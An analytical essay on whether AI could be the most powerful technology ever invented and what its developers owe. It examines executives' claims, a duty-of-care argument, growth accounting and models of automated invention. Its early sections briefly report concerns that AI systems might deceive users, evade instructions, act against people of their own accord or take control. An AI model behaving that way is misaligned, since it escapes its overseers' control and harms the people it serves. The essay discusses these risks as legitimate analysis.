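# Whether AI could become the most powerful technology ever invented, and what its developers owe if so

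## The claim and the argument built on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with machines that do mental work, such as writing, programming or diagnosing an illness. A handful of companies build the strongest AI systems. The people who run these companies call AI the most powerful technology in history, or something close to that, and warn that it could do catastrophic harm. They conclude that whoever builds something so powerful has a moral duty to make it safe.

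Most of these statements are about advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work. Today's strongest models are steps towards it, so the claim is largely a forecast. The claim is also much older than the companies that now repeat it.

### Where the claim comes from

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, expected thinking machines to overtake people. In 1951 he wrote that they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control (reprinted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He also warned that year that even if people could still turn off the power at strategic moments, they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

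I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German naval codes during the war, supplied a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. This is his best-known line, but people often leave out the condition when they quote it.

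Good (1965) concluded from this that people should hurry. He opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He seems to have changed his mind. According to his assistant, he wrote in an unpublished 1998 note that he suspected such a machine would lead to human extinction.

Company heads took up the theme half a century after Good's paper. On 11 December 2015 OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a nonprofit research company with $1 billion in pledges. Its founders wrote that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do if built or used incorrectly. Earlier that year Sam Altman, its co-chair and later its chief executive, had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued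 existence of humanity" in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*.

Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, made the comparison that newspapers repeat most. At a company event in 2018 he called AI "more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire", and he said much the same on American television in 2023 (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be 'more profound'*). In 2018 he also said that fire "kills people, too", and that people had to overcome its downsides before they could harness it. When Pichai repeated the comparison to the BBC, Gizmodo objected that he never defined artificial intelligence. The objection is fair, because a ranking of technologies means little until the speaker has said what he is ranking.

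Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". He defined the "powerful AI" he had in mind as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such a system might be one to two years away, or considerably further.

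Ten months later, on 19 November 2026, Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. In his message that day, which the Hindustan Times quoted, Amodei traced the company to the belief that "the most powerful technology of our time" should benefit humankind. This is a weaker claim than Pichai's because "of our time" compares AI only with other current technologies, not with fire.

### Who builds the models, and what they decide

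A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. The companies' histories overlap. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, was a co-chair of OpenAI in 2015. Amodei worked at Google Brain, which Google later merged into Google DeepMind. He then helped lead work on OpenAI's early language models before he and six colleagues left to start Anthropic.

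A model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what it does. The developer sets them through training, not by hand. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer's computers run through an enormous quantity of text and have the model predict each next fragment. They compare each prediction with the real text and adjust the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. After enough repetitions, the model can produce fluent prose and working code, because predicting them well takes much of the same skill as writing them. The developer chooses the data and computing power for this stage, and these choices largely determine how capable the model will be.

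Next, in post-training, the developer rewards the answers and completed tasks it likes and discourages others, until the model behaves like a helpful assistant or a competent programmer. The company again chooses which behaviour to reward, but it has only loose control over the result. Amodei compares the process to "growing" something rather than building it. He says that pre-training leaves a model with a wide range of humanlike characters, and that researchers believe post-training selects among these more than it gives the model a new goal.

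The developer's staff, and sometimes outsiders, then test how well the model programs or reasons, whether it would help someone make a weapon, and whether it deceives its users or evades instructions. The developer decides which tests to run, how long to spend on them, and what result would make it hold the model back. A clean result is only partial evidence that the model is safe, because models behave differently in different circumstances and the tests may miss a fault from training.

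Release can mean several things. The developer may offer the model through its own app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reported that most of Anthropic's revenue came through its API. Either way, the model stays on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, restrict access or withdraw the model. The developer may instead publish the weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run and alter the model, and nobody can then recall it. OpenAI hesitated to publish the weights of GPT-2, one of its early language models. In *Our principles*, Altman now calls that worry misplaced but says the company learned "iterative deployment" from it, which means releasing systems in steps and learning from each. A developer can also use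 a model internally before any customer sees it, and Anthropic already has AI write much of its code.

An AI system can cause harm because it is misaligned or because someone misuses it. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, within the limits they set; a misaligned model pursues something else. Misuse is harm that a person does with a model that follows instructions. In *The OpenAI Mission*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman made the same distinction, worrying separately about a system whose operator had specified its goals badly and about malicious people subverting one. Altman has used "alignment" more broadly. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes him describing it as getting AI to act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". By that definition, a model that faithfully helps a terrorist is also misaligned.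 The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates misalignment from misuse, which call for different precautions.

### The argument in steps

Put in order, the developers' reasoning runs like this:

1. Advanced AI could have larger effects than any earlier technology, including catastrophic ones.
2. Developers can foresee and influence those effects.
3. Whoever can foresee and influence grave risks to others that they create must guard against them.
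4. So developers must ensure that advanced AI is safe.
5. That duty outweighs commercial gain.

Amodei stated the first step in September 2026, in a remark quoted in WOKV's *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?*: "because it is such a powerful technology, these risks are serious." His January essay warns that AI systems might act against people of their own accord, that terrorists might use them for destruction, and that a government or company might use them to seize power. It also lists mass unemployment with extreme concentration of wealth, and side effects that nobody can identify in advance. The word "could" in premise 1 matters because Amodei says his warnings don't convey certainty "or even likelihood", and he rejects the view that disaster is inevitable. The argument still holds, since people ordinarily have to guard against grave harms even when those harms probably won't happen.

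Premise 2 is harder for him to defend. At the stock market debut he argued that avoiding the hazards depends entirely on deliberate choices by developers, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*. Yet in his essay he describes AI systems as unpredictable and hard to control, and he asks governments to act as well. The two positions are consistent only if foresight requires no more than a driver has in fog, who can't tell what he will hit but knows that he may hit something and that slowing down would help. If developers have that kind of foresight, premise 2 holds, but "entirely" is too strong.

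Premise 3 is the moral one, and nothing in it is specific to AI. It states a forward-looking responsibility, which is a duty to make something happen or prevent it, as opposed to blame for what has already happened. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, accepted such a duty on the day of the company's IPO debut, when she described protecting against potential harm as the company's responsibility, according to Mint's *As Anthropic IPO debuts, founders see AI accelerating medical breakthroughs, transforming lives*. The phrase "that they create" is open to an objection. Her brother writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast", so a developer could argue that the risk would exist whether or not it built the technology.

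Step 4 does not follow from premise 3, because guarding against a risk means taking reasonable precautions, which lawyers call a duty of care, while ensuring safety means guaranteeing the outcome. The difference may be large for a technology that its makers call unpredictable. One repair is to read step 4 as a duty to take every reasonable precaution. The other is to keep the guarantee, but then a developer that cannot give it must not build the system at all. Some critics take this second position. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that his former employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". On the day of the debut, a protester at Anthropic's headquarters displayed the line "I urge you to urge me to stop", which a television comedy had attributed to Amodei.

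Company statements tend to fall between the two readings. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says that powerful systems "must remain safe", which sounds like a guarantee. Amodei promised at the debut to take as long as necessary "to have confidence" that his systems are safe, which is a softer standard, and the company itself judges when it has been met.

Step 5 does not follow from step 4 either, because it requires the further judgement that grave harm to outsiders counts for more than profit to owners. Few people would dispute that when the harm is a catastrophe and the gain is a higher quarterly profit. But developers may also be weighing safety against medical benefits. The Amodeis' father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Dario Amodei believes that AI could compress a century of medical progress into a decade. If he is right, delay would also lead to deaths,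 and a company could cite those deaths in good faith or as an excuse for haste. He concedes that the financial incentive is strong, calling AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization struggles to restrain it at all.

Steps 2 to 4 would be unaffected if premise 1 dropped "larger than any earlier technology" and kept only "catastrophic". The owner of an explosives store, for example, has a duty to the neighbours even though explosives are not the most powerful technology ever invented. Showing that AI is no more powerful than electricity would therefore not release anyone from the duty. Unequalled power would raise the level of precaution that counts as reasonable and make step 5 easier to defend, but it would not show that anyone can make AI safe or should build it.

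### Is the claim advertising?

A company that calls its product the most powerful technology in history is also promoting it, which invites suspicion. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of Altman's statements about the future read like "hustles" or "pitches". Warnings about danger can also promote a product, because only a powerful technology could be that dangerous. The State of AI, an online publication, argues that existential risk was for years an "unusually cheap" subject for Anthropic, and one that set it apart from rivals as the safety-conscious laboratory. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports critics' complaint that the company dwells on catastrophe while presenting itself as the answer to it. According to Big Technology, others in Silicon Valley suspect that Amodei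 wants to slow AI down and shut out the competition.

Anthropic's founders do have a financial interest, since each of the seven expected to hold shares worth more than $17 billion after the listing. That interest affects how much a listener should learn from their statements, but not whether the statements are true. The Bayes factor, a term that Good himself probably coined, measures this. It is the chance that someone would assert a claim if it were true, divided by the chance that he would assert it if it were false. Multiplying the odds on the claim before hearing him by this factor gives the odds afterward. Suppose, using invented figures, that a listener gives the claim a 20 percent chance and guesses that a chief executive with shares to sell would make it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. The factor is 1.125, which raises the 20 percent to about 22. If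 the executive would make the claim in either case, the factor is 1 and the listener learns nothing. The speech would count against the claim only if executives were more likely to talk this way when it is false. That is possible, since a company with a disappointing product has reason to talk about the future, but showing it would take separate evidence.

Turing and Good had no AI company to promote, so marketing cannot explain where the idea came from, though it may explain how often people now hear it. Altman's 2015 post is less clear-cut. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts*, a reprint on the forum LessWrong, notes that the post predates OpenAI, but Altman was already investing in technology companies. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, records him telling a conference in June 2015 that AI would probably end the world but that in the meantime "there'll be great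 companies".

Anthropic's share prospectus is weaker evidence of sincerity than it may seem. It has 93 pages of risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and false statements in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. But excessive warnings carry little legal risk, because investors find it harder to sue over a danger the company disclosed. A careful lawyer would therefore list such risks even if they were very unlikely.

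People who play the danger down can have interests too. When Amodei called for limits on the export of advanced chips to China, Jensen Huang publicly rebuked him. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips. Both men's claims deserve the same skepticism, so it makes sense to look for evidence from people who gain little either way. One such source, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. This finding is more relevant to Good's mechanism than to Pichai's ranking, because it measures how quickly one company builds models, and a company can double its pace without its products changing the world as much as fire did.

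## What it means for a technology to be the most powerful

Sundar Pichai has defended his ranking of AI on more than one ground. In 2018 he pointed to fire's benefits and dangers. In 2023 he said on American television that AI "gets to the essence of what intelligence is" and would one day be far more capable than anything people had seen, as Prakash reported. A technology could rank first on one of these grounds and last on another, so the ranking depends on which he means.

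### Four meanings of power

People who call AI the most powerful technology may be judging power by output, breadth, harm or autonomy. Output is how far a technology raises production and living standards, and breadth is how many activities use it. Harm is the worst it could do through misuse or accident. Autonomy is its capacity to pursue a goal without a person directing each step.

A technology can easily have one of these properties without the others. Nuclear weapons could destroy a country in an afternoon, but hardly anyone uses them for anything. Autonomy adds to a technology's power only when the technology can also do something that matters. A sheepdog, for example, chooses its own path around the flock, which a hydrogen bomb can't do, but the sheepdog is still less powerful.

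Even production and living standards can diverge. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes industrialization as a process in which workers often lost their jobs before most people gained. But in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the first industrial revolution is not a precedent for a technology that badly damages workers' living standards.

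### General-purpose technology and transformative AI

Economists call a technology with great breadth a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined the term in 1995 using three criteria, which *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) restates. Such a technology is pervasive, because people can adapt it to many different tasks. It is dynamic, because it keeps improving and so yields a long series of gains. It also prompts complementary inventions, which make the original more valuable and encourage more people to use it. Electricity meets all three criteria. It reached homes and factories, generators and motors kept improving, and inventors used it to make light bulbs and telephones.

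Nuclear weapons improved enormously after 1945 but have too few uses to count as pervasive. Synthetic fertiliser feeds a large part of humanity but is used almost entirely in farming. *Economic Transformations*, by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, lists 24 general-purpose technologies from the last 10,000 years, including writing but neither of these. Fire is not on the list because people had mastered it long before that period began.

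Economists mostly see AI as a candidate general-purpose technology. The IMF, in *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), judged that it is likely to be one. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argued that it was beginning to emerge as one, while Gabriel and Kasirzadeh write more cautiously that it may soon have the required properties. But qualifying would do little to settle Pichai's claim, because none of the three criteria specifies how large the effect must be.

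Transformative AI is a term about size. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy as AI that changes the world about as much as farming or industrialization did, or more. He also described three kinds of system that would probably qualify:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
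- AI that could do, at roughly human cost, the work behind most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages in 2016.
- AI for surveillance, weapons or some other purpose that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The industrial revolution is a very demanding standard. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) plot world output and war-making capacity over about 4,000 years, and both curves turn sharply upward with industrialization. They distinguish how broad a change is from how extreme it is, and sort AI into three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. AI at the next level would match the impact of electricity. Only "radically transformative" AI, the highest level, would match the industrial revolution and so correspond to Karnofsky's term. They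 find no consensus that any technology has reached that level alone. If AI did, it would have a good claim to being the most powerful technology, measured by output.

### What economic historians can measure

There are estimates of how much steam, electricity and computers added to output. Crafts used growth accounting, a method that divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. A technology contributes to this growth when workers get more of its equipment, and when equipment that provides the same service becomes cheaper to supply. To estimate the first effect, the historian multiplies the growth of the equipment per worker by the share of national income that its owners earn from it.

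*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) applies this to Britain. Between 1870 and 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, and stationary steam engines earned 2.2 percent of national income. Multiplying the two gives about 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. Cheaper steam power added 0.05 points and railways 0.07, for a total of 0.21. Steam's contribution had been 0.01 points a year in 1760–1800, 0.02 in 1800–30 and 0.20 in 1830–50, and it peaked at 0.38 in 1850–70. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but in 1830 steam still supplied no more power than water did, and steam engines made up only about 1.5 percent of the capital stock.

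Electricity contributed more to growth. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) estimates that it added 0.56 percentage points a year to American growth in 1899–1929 and 0.98 in the 1920s alone. ITIF (2018) cites another estimate, that electricity and the internal combustion engine together accounted for 30 percent of American productivity growth from 1899 to 1941. Computers and telecommunications added still more, with 0.69 points a year in 1974–90 and 1.86 in 1996–2000.

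Taken literally, the yearly figures in the 2003 paper imply that computers and telecommunications have been more powerful than the steam engine. Compounded over 150 years, steam's direct contribution raised British output per worker by about 23 percent. Computers and telecommunications raised American output per worker by about 30 percent in the 28 years to 2001.

There are good reasons not to take the comparison literally. Statisticians adjusted computer prices for improvements in quality but could not do the same for steam engines. Crafts estimated that this adjustment accounts for a little under 0.2 points of computers' yearly contribution. He also left out steam's spillovers, the gains in other industries that the engines' owners didn't capture. But he included electricity's spillovers, which came mainly from redesigned factories, and without them its figure for the 1920s would fall from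 0.98 to about 0.3. When he tried a generous upper bound for steam's spillovers in the 2001 paper, however, steam still ranked behind computers.

A larger omission is that growth accounting does not count a technology's effect on later invention. By 2021 Crafts was arguing that the first industrial revolution mattered less for its immediate productivity gains than for a new "method of invention", which sped up technical progress for generations. Crafts thought AI might have a similar effect on research, and models of accelerating growth are based on this possibility.

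Official output figures also leave out much that people value. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarize work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz on how gross domestic product misses free digital goods and improvements in personalized services. Both matter for AI, so a low figure for AI's output would be only partial evidence that it had done little.

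### The ranking under each meaning

The figures in the table are Crafts's. The other entries are judgements, and no comparable output estimates exist for fire or writing.

| Technology | Output and living standards | Breadth | Greatest harm | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Very large, no estimate | Nearly universal | Burnt towns and forests | None: it spreads but has no goal |
| Writing | Very large, no estimate | Nearly universal | Indirect, through the orders and ideas it carries | None |
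| Steam engine | 0.01 to 0.38 points a year, Britain, 1760–1910 | Mining, textiles and transport, then most industry | Boiler explosions; indirectly, industrial warfare | None |
| Electricity | 0.56 points a year, United States, 1899–1929 | Nearly universal | Local accidents; mass death if a society lost its supply | None |
| Synthetic fertiliser | Food for a large part of humanity | Farming | Pollution and explosions | None |
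| Nuclear weapons | Little or none | War and diplomacy | Destruction of whole countries | None: people decide to launch |
| AI today | No settled figure | Wide and growing | Serious misuse and accidents, no catastrophe so far | Some: agents complete tasks of many steps |
| AI as forecast | As large as the industrial revolution, or larger | Most intellectual work | Catastrophe, by developers' own account | High: works alone for days or weeks |

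No technology ranks first on every measure. Electricity ranks above steam on output per year. Fire, writing and electricity rank far above nuclear weapons on breadth, but nuclear weapons rank first on harm by a wide margin. Today's AI already ranks first on autonomy, since none of the six older technologies works towards a goal by itself. The claim that AI is the most powerful technology is therefore true today if power means autonomy, but it is a forecast if power means output, breadth or harm.

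The last row is also weaker evidence than the rows above it, because it describes something that doesn't exist yet. The economists who wrote for Agrawal and colleagues' volume were told to "suspend disbelief" and assume that transformative AI had arrived, so their chapters explore what would follow and can't confirm that it will arrive. One contributor, Ben Jones, argued that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would hold back innovation even if machine intelligence were unlimited.

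People concerned about harm often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Two bombs killed more than 100,000 people in 1945, so what these weapons can do is known from experience rather than forecasts. A bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which governments guard, whereas anyone can copy an AI model once its developer has published the weights. The biggest difference is that AI, if forecasts are right, would combine the capacity for great harm with a wide range of uses. Governments can restrict nuclear weapons without giving up much else, but restricting a technology that hospitals and banks use every day would mean giving up far more.

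A technology's breadth can itself become a source of danger. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that trying to do without electricity now would very probably cause catastrophic loss of life, because hospitals and trade depend on it. They call a change like the adoption of electricity practically irreversible. But irreversibility alone doesn't make a technology powerful. Their example is the QWERTY keyboard, which typists have never managed to replace but which matters very little.

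### Who gets the credit when one technology depends on another

AI runs on electricity, so anyone ranking the two has to decide how much of AI's value to credit to electricity. Suppose, for illustration, that electricity alone adds 100 units of value to the world and AI adds another 50. The world would lose 50 units without AI, but all 150 without electricity, because AI would disappear too. If technologies are ranked by what the world would lose without them, AI can never overtake electricity, however much value it adds, and Pichai's ranking would be false.

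AI still ranks below electricity if the two technologies share their joint gain. Game theorists often divide such gains using the Shapley value, which averages what each part adds over every order in which the parts could arrive. Electricity adds 100 units if it comes first and 150 if it comes second, so it gets 125. AI adds nothing if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so it gets 25. If AI added 1,000 units instead of 50, electricity would get 600 and AI 500, which leaves electricity ahead by the same 100 units. AI can rank higher only if each technology gets credit just for what it added to the world that existed when it arrived, so Pichai must mean this if his claim is to have a chance of being true.

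How much a technology matters depends partly on what people could have used instead. Crafts (2001) cites an estimate by the historian G. N. von Tunzelmann that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower if Watt had never invented his engine. Mill owners could have kept using water power. Robert Fogel similarly concluded from his study of American railroads that no single innovation was vital to growth in the nineteenth century. By the same test, AI would get credit only for what it does better or more cheaply than the people and software that would otherwise do the work.

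The ranking also depends on what counts as a single technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that AI is arguably less a single technology than a method that produces a cluster of them, such as language processing and robotics. In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) propose treating AI as a large technical system, a term historians have applied to electricity grids, rather than as a general-purpose technology. Comparing all of AI with the steam engine alone favours AI. A fairer comparison would be with steam, railways, factories and machine tools together, which comes close to the industrial revolution itself.

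### Whether "could become" can be wrong

Many claims about AI's power are only that it could become the most powerful technology. If such a claim includes no date or probability, almost nothing could refute it short of a proof that such AI is impossible. After an ordinary disappointment, a defender can always ask for more time. The steam engine offers a precedent for a long wait, but later technologies weaken it. Crafts found a lag of about 80 years between Watt's engine and its main effect on productivity. The lag for electricity was about 40 years, and Crafts thought computers had taken effect quite fast.

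Karnofsky was more careful. In May 2016 he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more, a view that Open Philanthropy itself called very contentious. Half of that period has now passed, but even a probability with a deadline is hard to refute with one outcome. If 2036 arrives without transformative AI, the Bayes factor for Karnofsky's 10 percent against a skeptic's 1 percent is 0.90 divided by 0.99, or about 0.91, which barely favours the skeptic. If transformative AI does arrive by then, the factor is 10 in Karnofsky's favour.

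Evidence can bear on the claim sooner if the forecaster names intermediate steps. Karnofsky's test about jobs provides them, because researchers can check what share of 2016's work AI systems can do at comparable cost. If that share stopped growing for a long time, it would be evidence against his forecast well before 2036. But his estimate is not independent support for the developers, because he based it partly on conversations with three technical advisers, including Dario Amodei. He described the three as close friends and not a representative sample of researchers.

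### Which meaning the duty depends on

A technology's great benefits can create a duty to share it, which is different from the duty to make AI safe. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations while mothers and infants died in difficult births. The complaint against the family is that they did not share a safe and useful instrument. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technologies, which they define as both transformational and beneficial. A technology can meet that definition without being the most powerful ever invented.

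Autonomy affects who has to take precautions. Someone who fires a weapon has decided to do harm, but when an AI agent takes a harmful step that nobody ordered, there may be no person who made that decision. More of the burden then falls on those who built the agent or set it to work. Breadth increases the number of people a single fault can affect.

Developers' duty to guard against danger, like that of the owner of an explosives store, rests mainly on the harm their technology could do, so it applies even if the technology isn't the most powerful. Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser, but a store of it exploded in the port of Beirut in August 2020 and killed more than 200 people.

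Ranking technologies by their worst case can lead people to be most cautious about the wrong one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each year one technology has a 1 in 100 chance of killing 1,000 people, while another has a 1 in a million chance of killing a million. The first can be expected to kill 10 people a year and the second 1, although the second's worst case is far worse. Someone who thinks the largest disasters deserve extra weight may still worry more about the second, but they need to know the probability of the harm as well as its size to make that judgement, about AI or any other technology.

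## The argument from automated invention

Crafts's figures for steam, electricity and computers leave out most of each technology's effect on later invention, and the strongest case for ranking AI first rests on that effect. Humans thought up every earlier technology. AI could do some of that thinking and perhaps, in time, all of it. This would speed up invention of every kind, including the invention of better AI. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI that can do the work of human researchers would probably fit decades of technical progress into years or even months.

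If AI can automate invention, it differs in kind from every other technology in the ranking. Electricity made the light bulb possible, but a person still had to invent the bulb.

### From human thought to machine thought

People invented every earlier technology, but rarely alone. *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, a report by researchers at Google, argues that every past explosion of intelligence was social and that the next one will be too. This counts against the idea of a single machine that out-thinks everyone, which is close to what Good had in mind. It counts less against the argument's conclusion, because a developer can run many copies of a model and have them share results and check each other's work.

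*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many copies that could be. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That is enough for 20 million artificial researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that models with expert skill would cost no more to run than today's less skilled ones. Even 20 million researchers would still have to wait for slow experiments, such as drug trials, to finish.

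The next step, from helping people think to replacing them, is harder. Writing and computers have long helped people think, and engineers already use better chips to design better chips. Chan and colleagues say AI differs in how much of the work it could take over. As it does more of the tasks, each improvement in AI speeds up a larger part of the research that leads to the next improvement. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, objects that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI may learn to make those decisions too, but invention still might not keep accelerating, because new ideas may get harder to find.

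### The equation for new ideas

Economists often model invention with a single equation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take a version from a 1995 model by Charles Jones and apply it to AI:

new ideas per year = c × A^φ × L^λ

Here A is the stock of ideas, L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they make the search easier, as the microscope did for biologists, and negative if they make it harder because researchers have already made the easy ones. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers add. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas, and lower if researchers often duplicate each other's work.

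While people do the research, L depends on population and budgets. Once machines do it, better ideas raise L by producing more researchers or better ones. If L is proportional to A, new ideas per year are proportional to A^(φ+λ), and dividing by A shows that the growth rate of ideas is proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). Growth then speeds up as ideas accumulate if φ + λ is more than 1, stays constant if it is exactly 1, and slows down if it is less than 1, even though machines do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an intelligence explosion follows only under a condition like φ + λ > 1, whereas I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

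When φ is below 1, the condition is equivalent to λ/(1−φ) being greater than 1. Economists call this ratio the return to research effort, or r, and can estimate it from historical data without knowing φ and λ separately. Over a period in which ideas grew at a steady rate, r is the number of times the stock of ideas doubled for each doubling of research effort.

The American economy as a whole falls well below the line. Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, quotes the finding of Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) states the same finding in terms of research effort, which has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. If that growth is a round 2 percent a year, ideas double about every 35 years, so r is 13/35, or 0.37. If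 λ is also 1, φ is about −1.7 and λ + φ is about −0.7. With these values, if research effort grew only in proportion to ideas, growth would fall from 2 percent to about 0.6 percent by the time ideas had doubled.

Computer chips fall on the other side. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is about 4.2 doublings of research effort. Density doubled about every two years, or about 20 times over roughly 40 years, so r is 20/4.2, or 4.8. With λ at 1 again, φ is about 0.8 and their sum is 1.8. If research effort had grown in proportion to density, each doubling would have taken 58 percent as long as the one before, and an infinite number of doublings would have fitted into less than five years.

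That is physically impossible, so the equation cannot hold forever. The chip case also relies heavily on assuming that effort grows in proportion to A. A chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much research, and chips became about a million times denser without increasing anyone's wealth by the same factor. The important question for AI is therefore how much doubling software quality adds to the research workforce, and Chan and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how best to measure that quality.

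For AI software, they rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Averaging the underlying figures gives a φ of about −0.01 and a λ of 1.40, which sum to 1.39. If AI did all the research and nothing else slowed progress, each doubling of software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

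This evidence is weaker than the precise figures suggest. In two of the three areas, the 90 percent interval for r includes values below 1. A λ of 1.40 also looks too high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies new ideas by 2.6. This is probably because computing power was growing quickly at the same time, and the estimate includes some of its effect. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would bias r upward. They also say r might be too low, partly because most estimates leave out improvements made to a model after pre-training.

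### When machines also make the goods

The argument so far assumes that machines do only research. If they also produce goods, economic growth can accelerate with a much lower return to research, because growth in output pays for more machines, which do more research.

A simplified model shows how much this changes the threshold. Suppose research effort grows in proportion to the stock of machines, and a 1 percent larger stock of machines raises output by α percent. Firms invest a fixed share of output in new machines. In steady growth, machines and output grow at the same rate. That rate equals the growth rate of ideas, g, plus α times the growth rate of machines, so machines grow at g/(1−α). If research effort also grows at that rate, ideas grow at r × g/(1−α), which exceeds g whenever r + α exceeds 1.

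The usual textbook value of α is about one third. Adding the American economy's r of 0.37 gives 0.70, so growth would still slow down. If machines took over enough production to raise α to two thirds, the sum would be 1.04 and growth would accelerate, although φ + λ would still be −0.7. If machines did all the production, α would be 1 and any positive return to research would be enough for growth to accelerate.

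Cunningham and colleagues derive a fuller condition, in which output also pays for the data and computing power used in training. A small version of this loop already exists, since an AI company whose models improve earns more and buys more chips. The larger version involves power stations, chip factories and eventually most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower than a loop that involves only software, and leave it out of their main calculation.

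### What one slow task can do

The equation treats research effort as one quantity, but research consists of many tasks, and some may be both essential and hard to automate. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that such tasks can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas.

Suppose a laboratory has two equally important tasks, designing experiments and running them, and its output is the harmonic mean of the two:

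output = 2 / (1/design + 1/running)

If the laboratory starts with one unit each of design and experiments, output is 1. With ten times as much design, output rises only to 1.8. With unlimited design, 1/design falls to zero and output reaches 2, so no improvement in design can more than double what the laboratory produces. If the designers whom AI has replaced start running experiments, and this doubles the amount of experimental work, the limit rises to 4. Aghion and colleagues make the general point that automation lets people concentrate on fewer tasks, but those tasks still limit output.

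Making five of ten tasks unlimited only doubles output, whereas making nine of them unlimited multiplies it by ten. This is why Jones thinks the large gains will come only once AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links.

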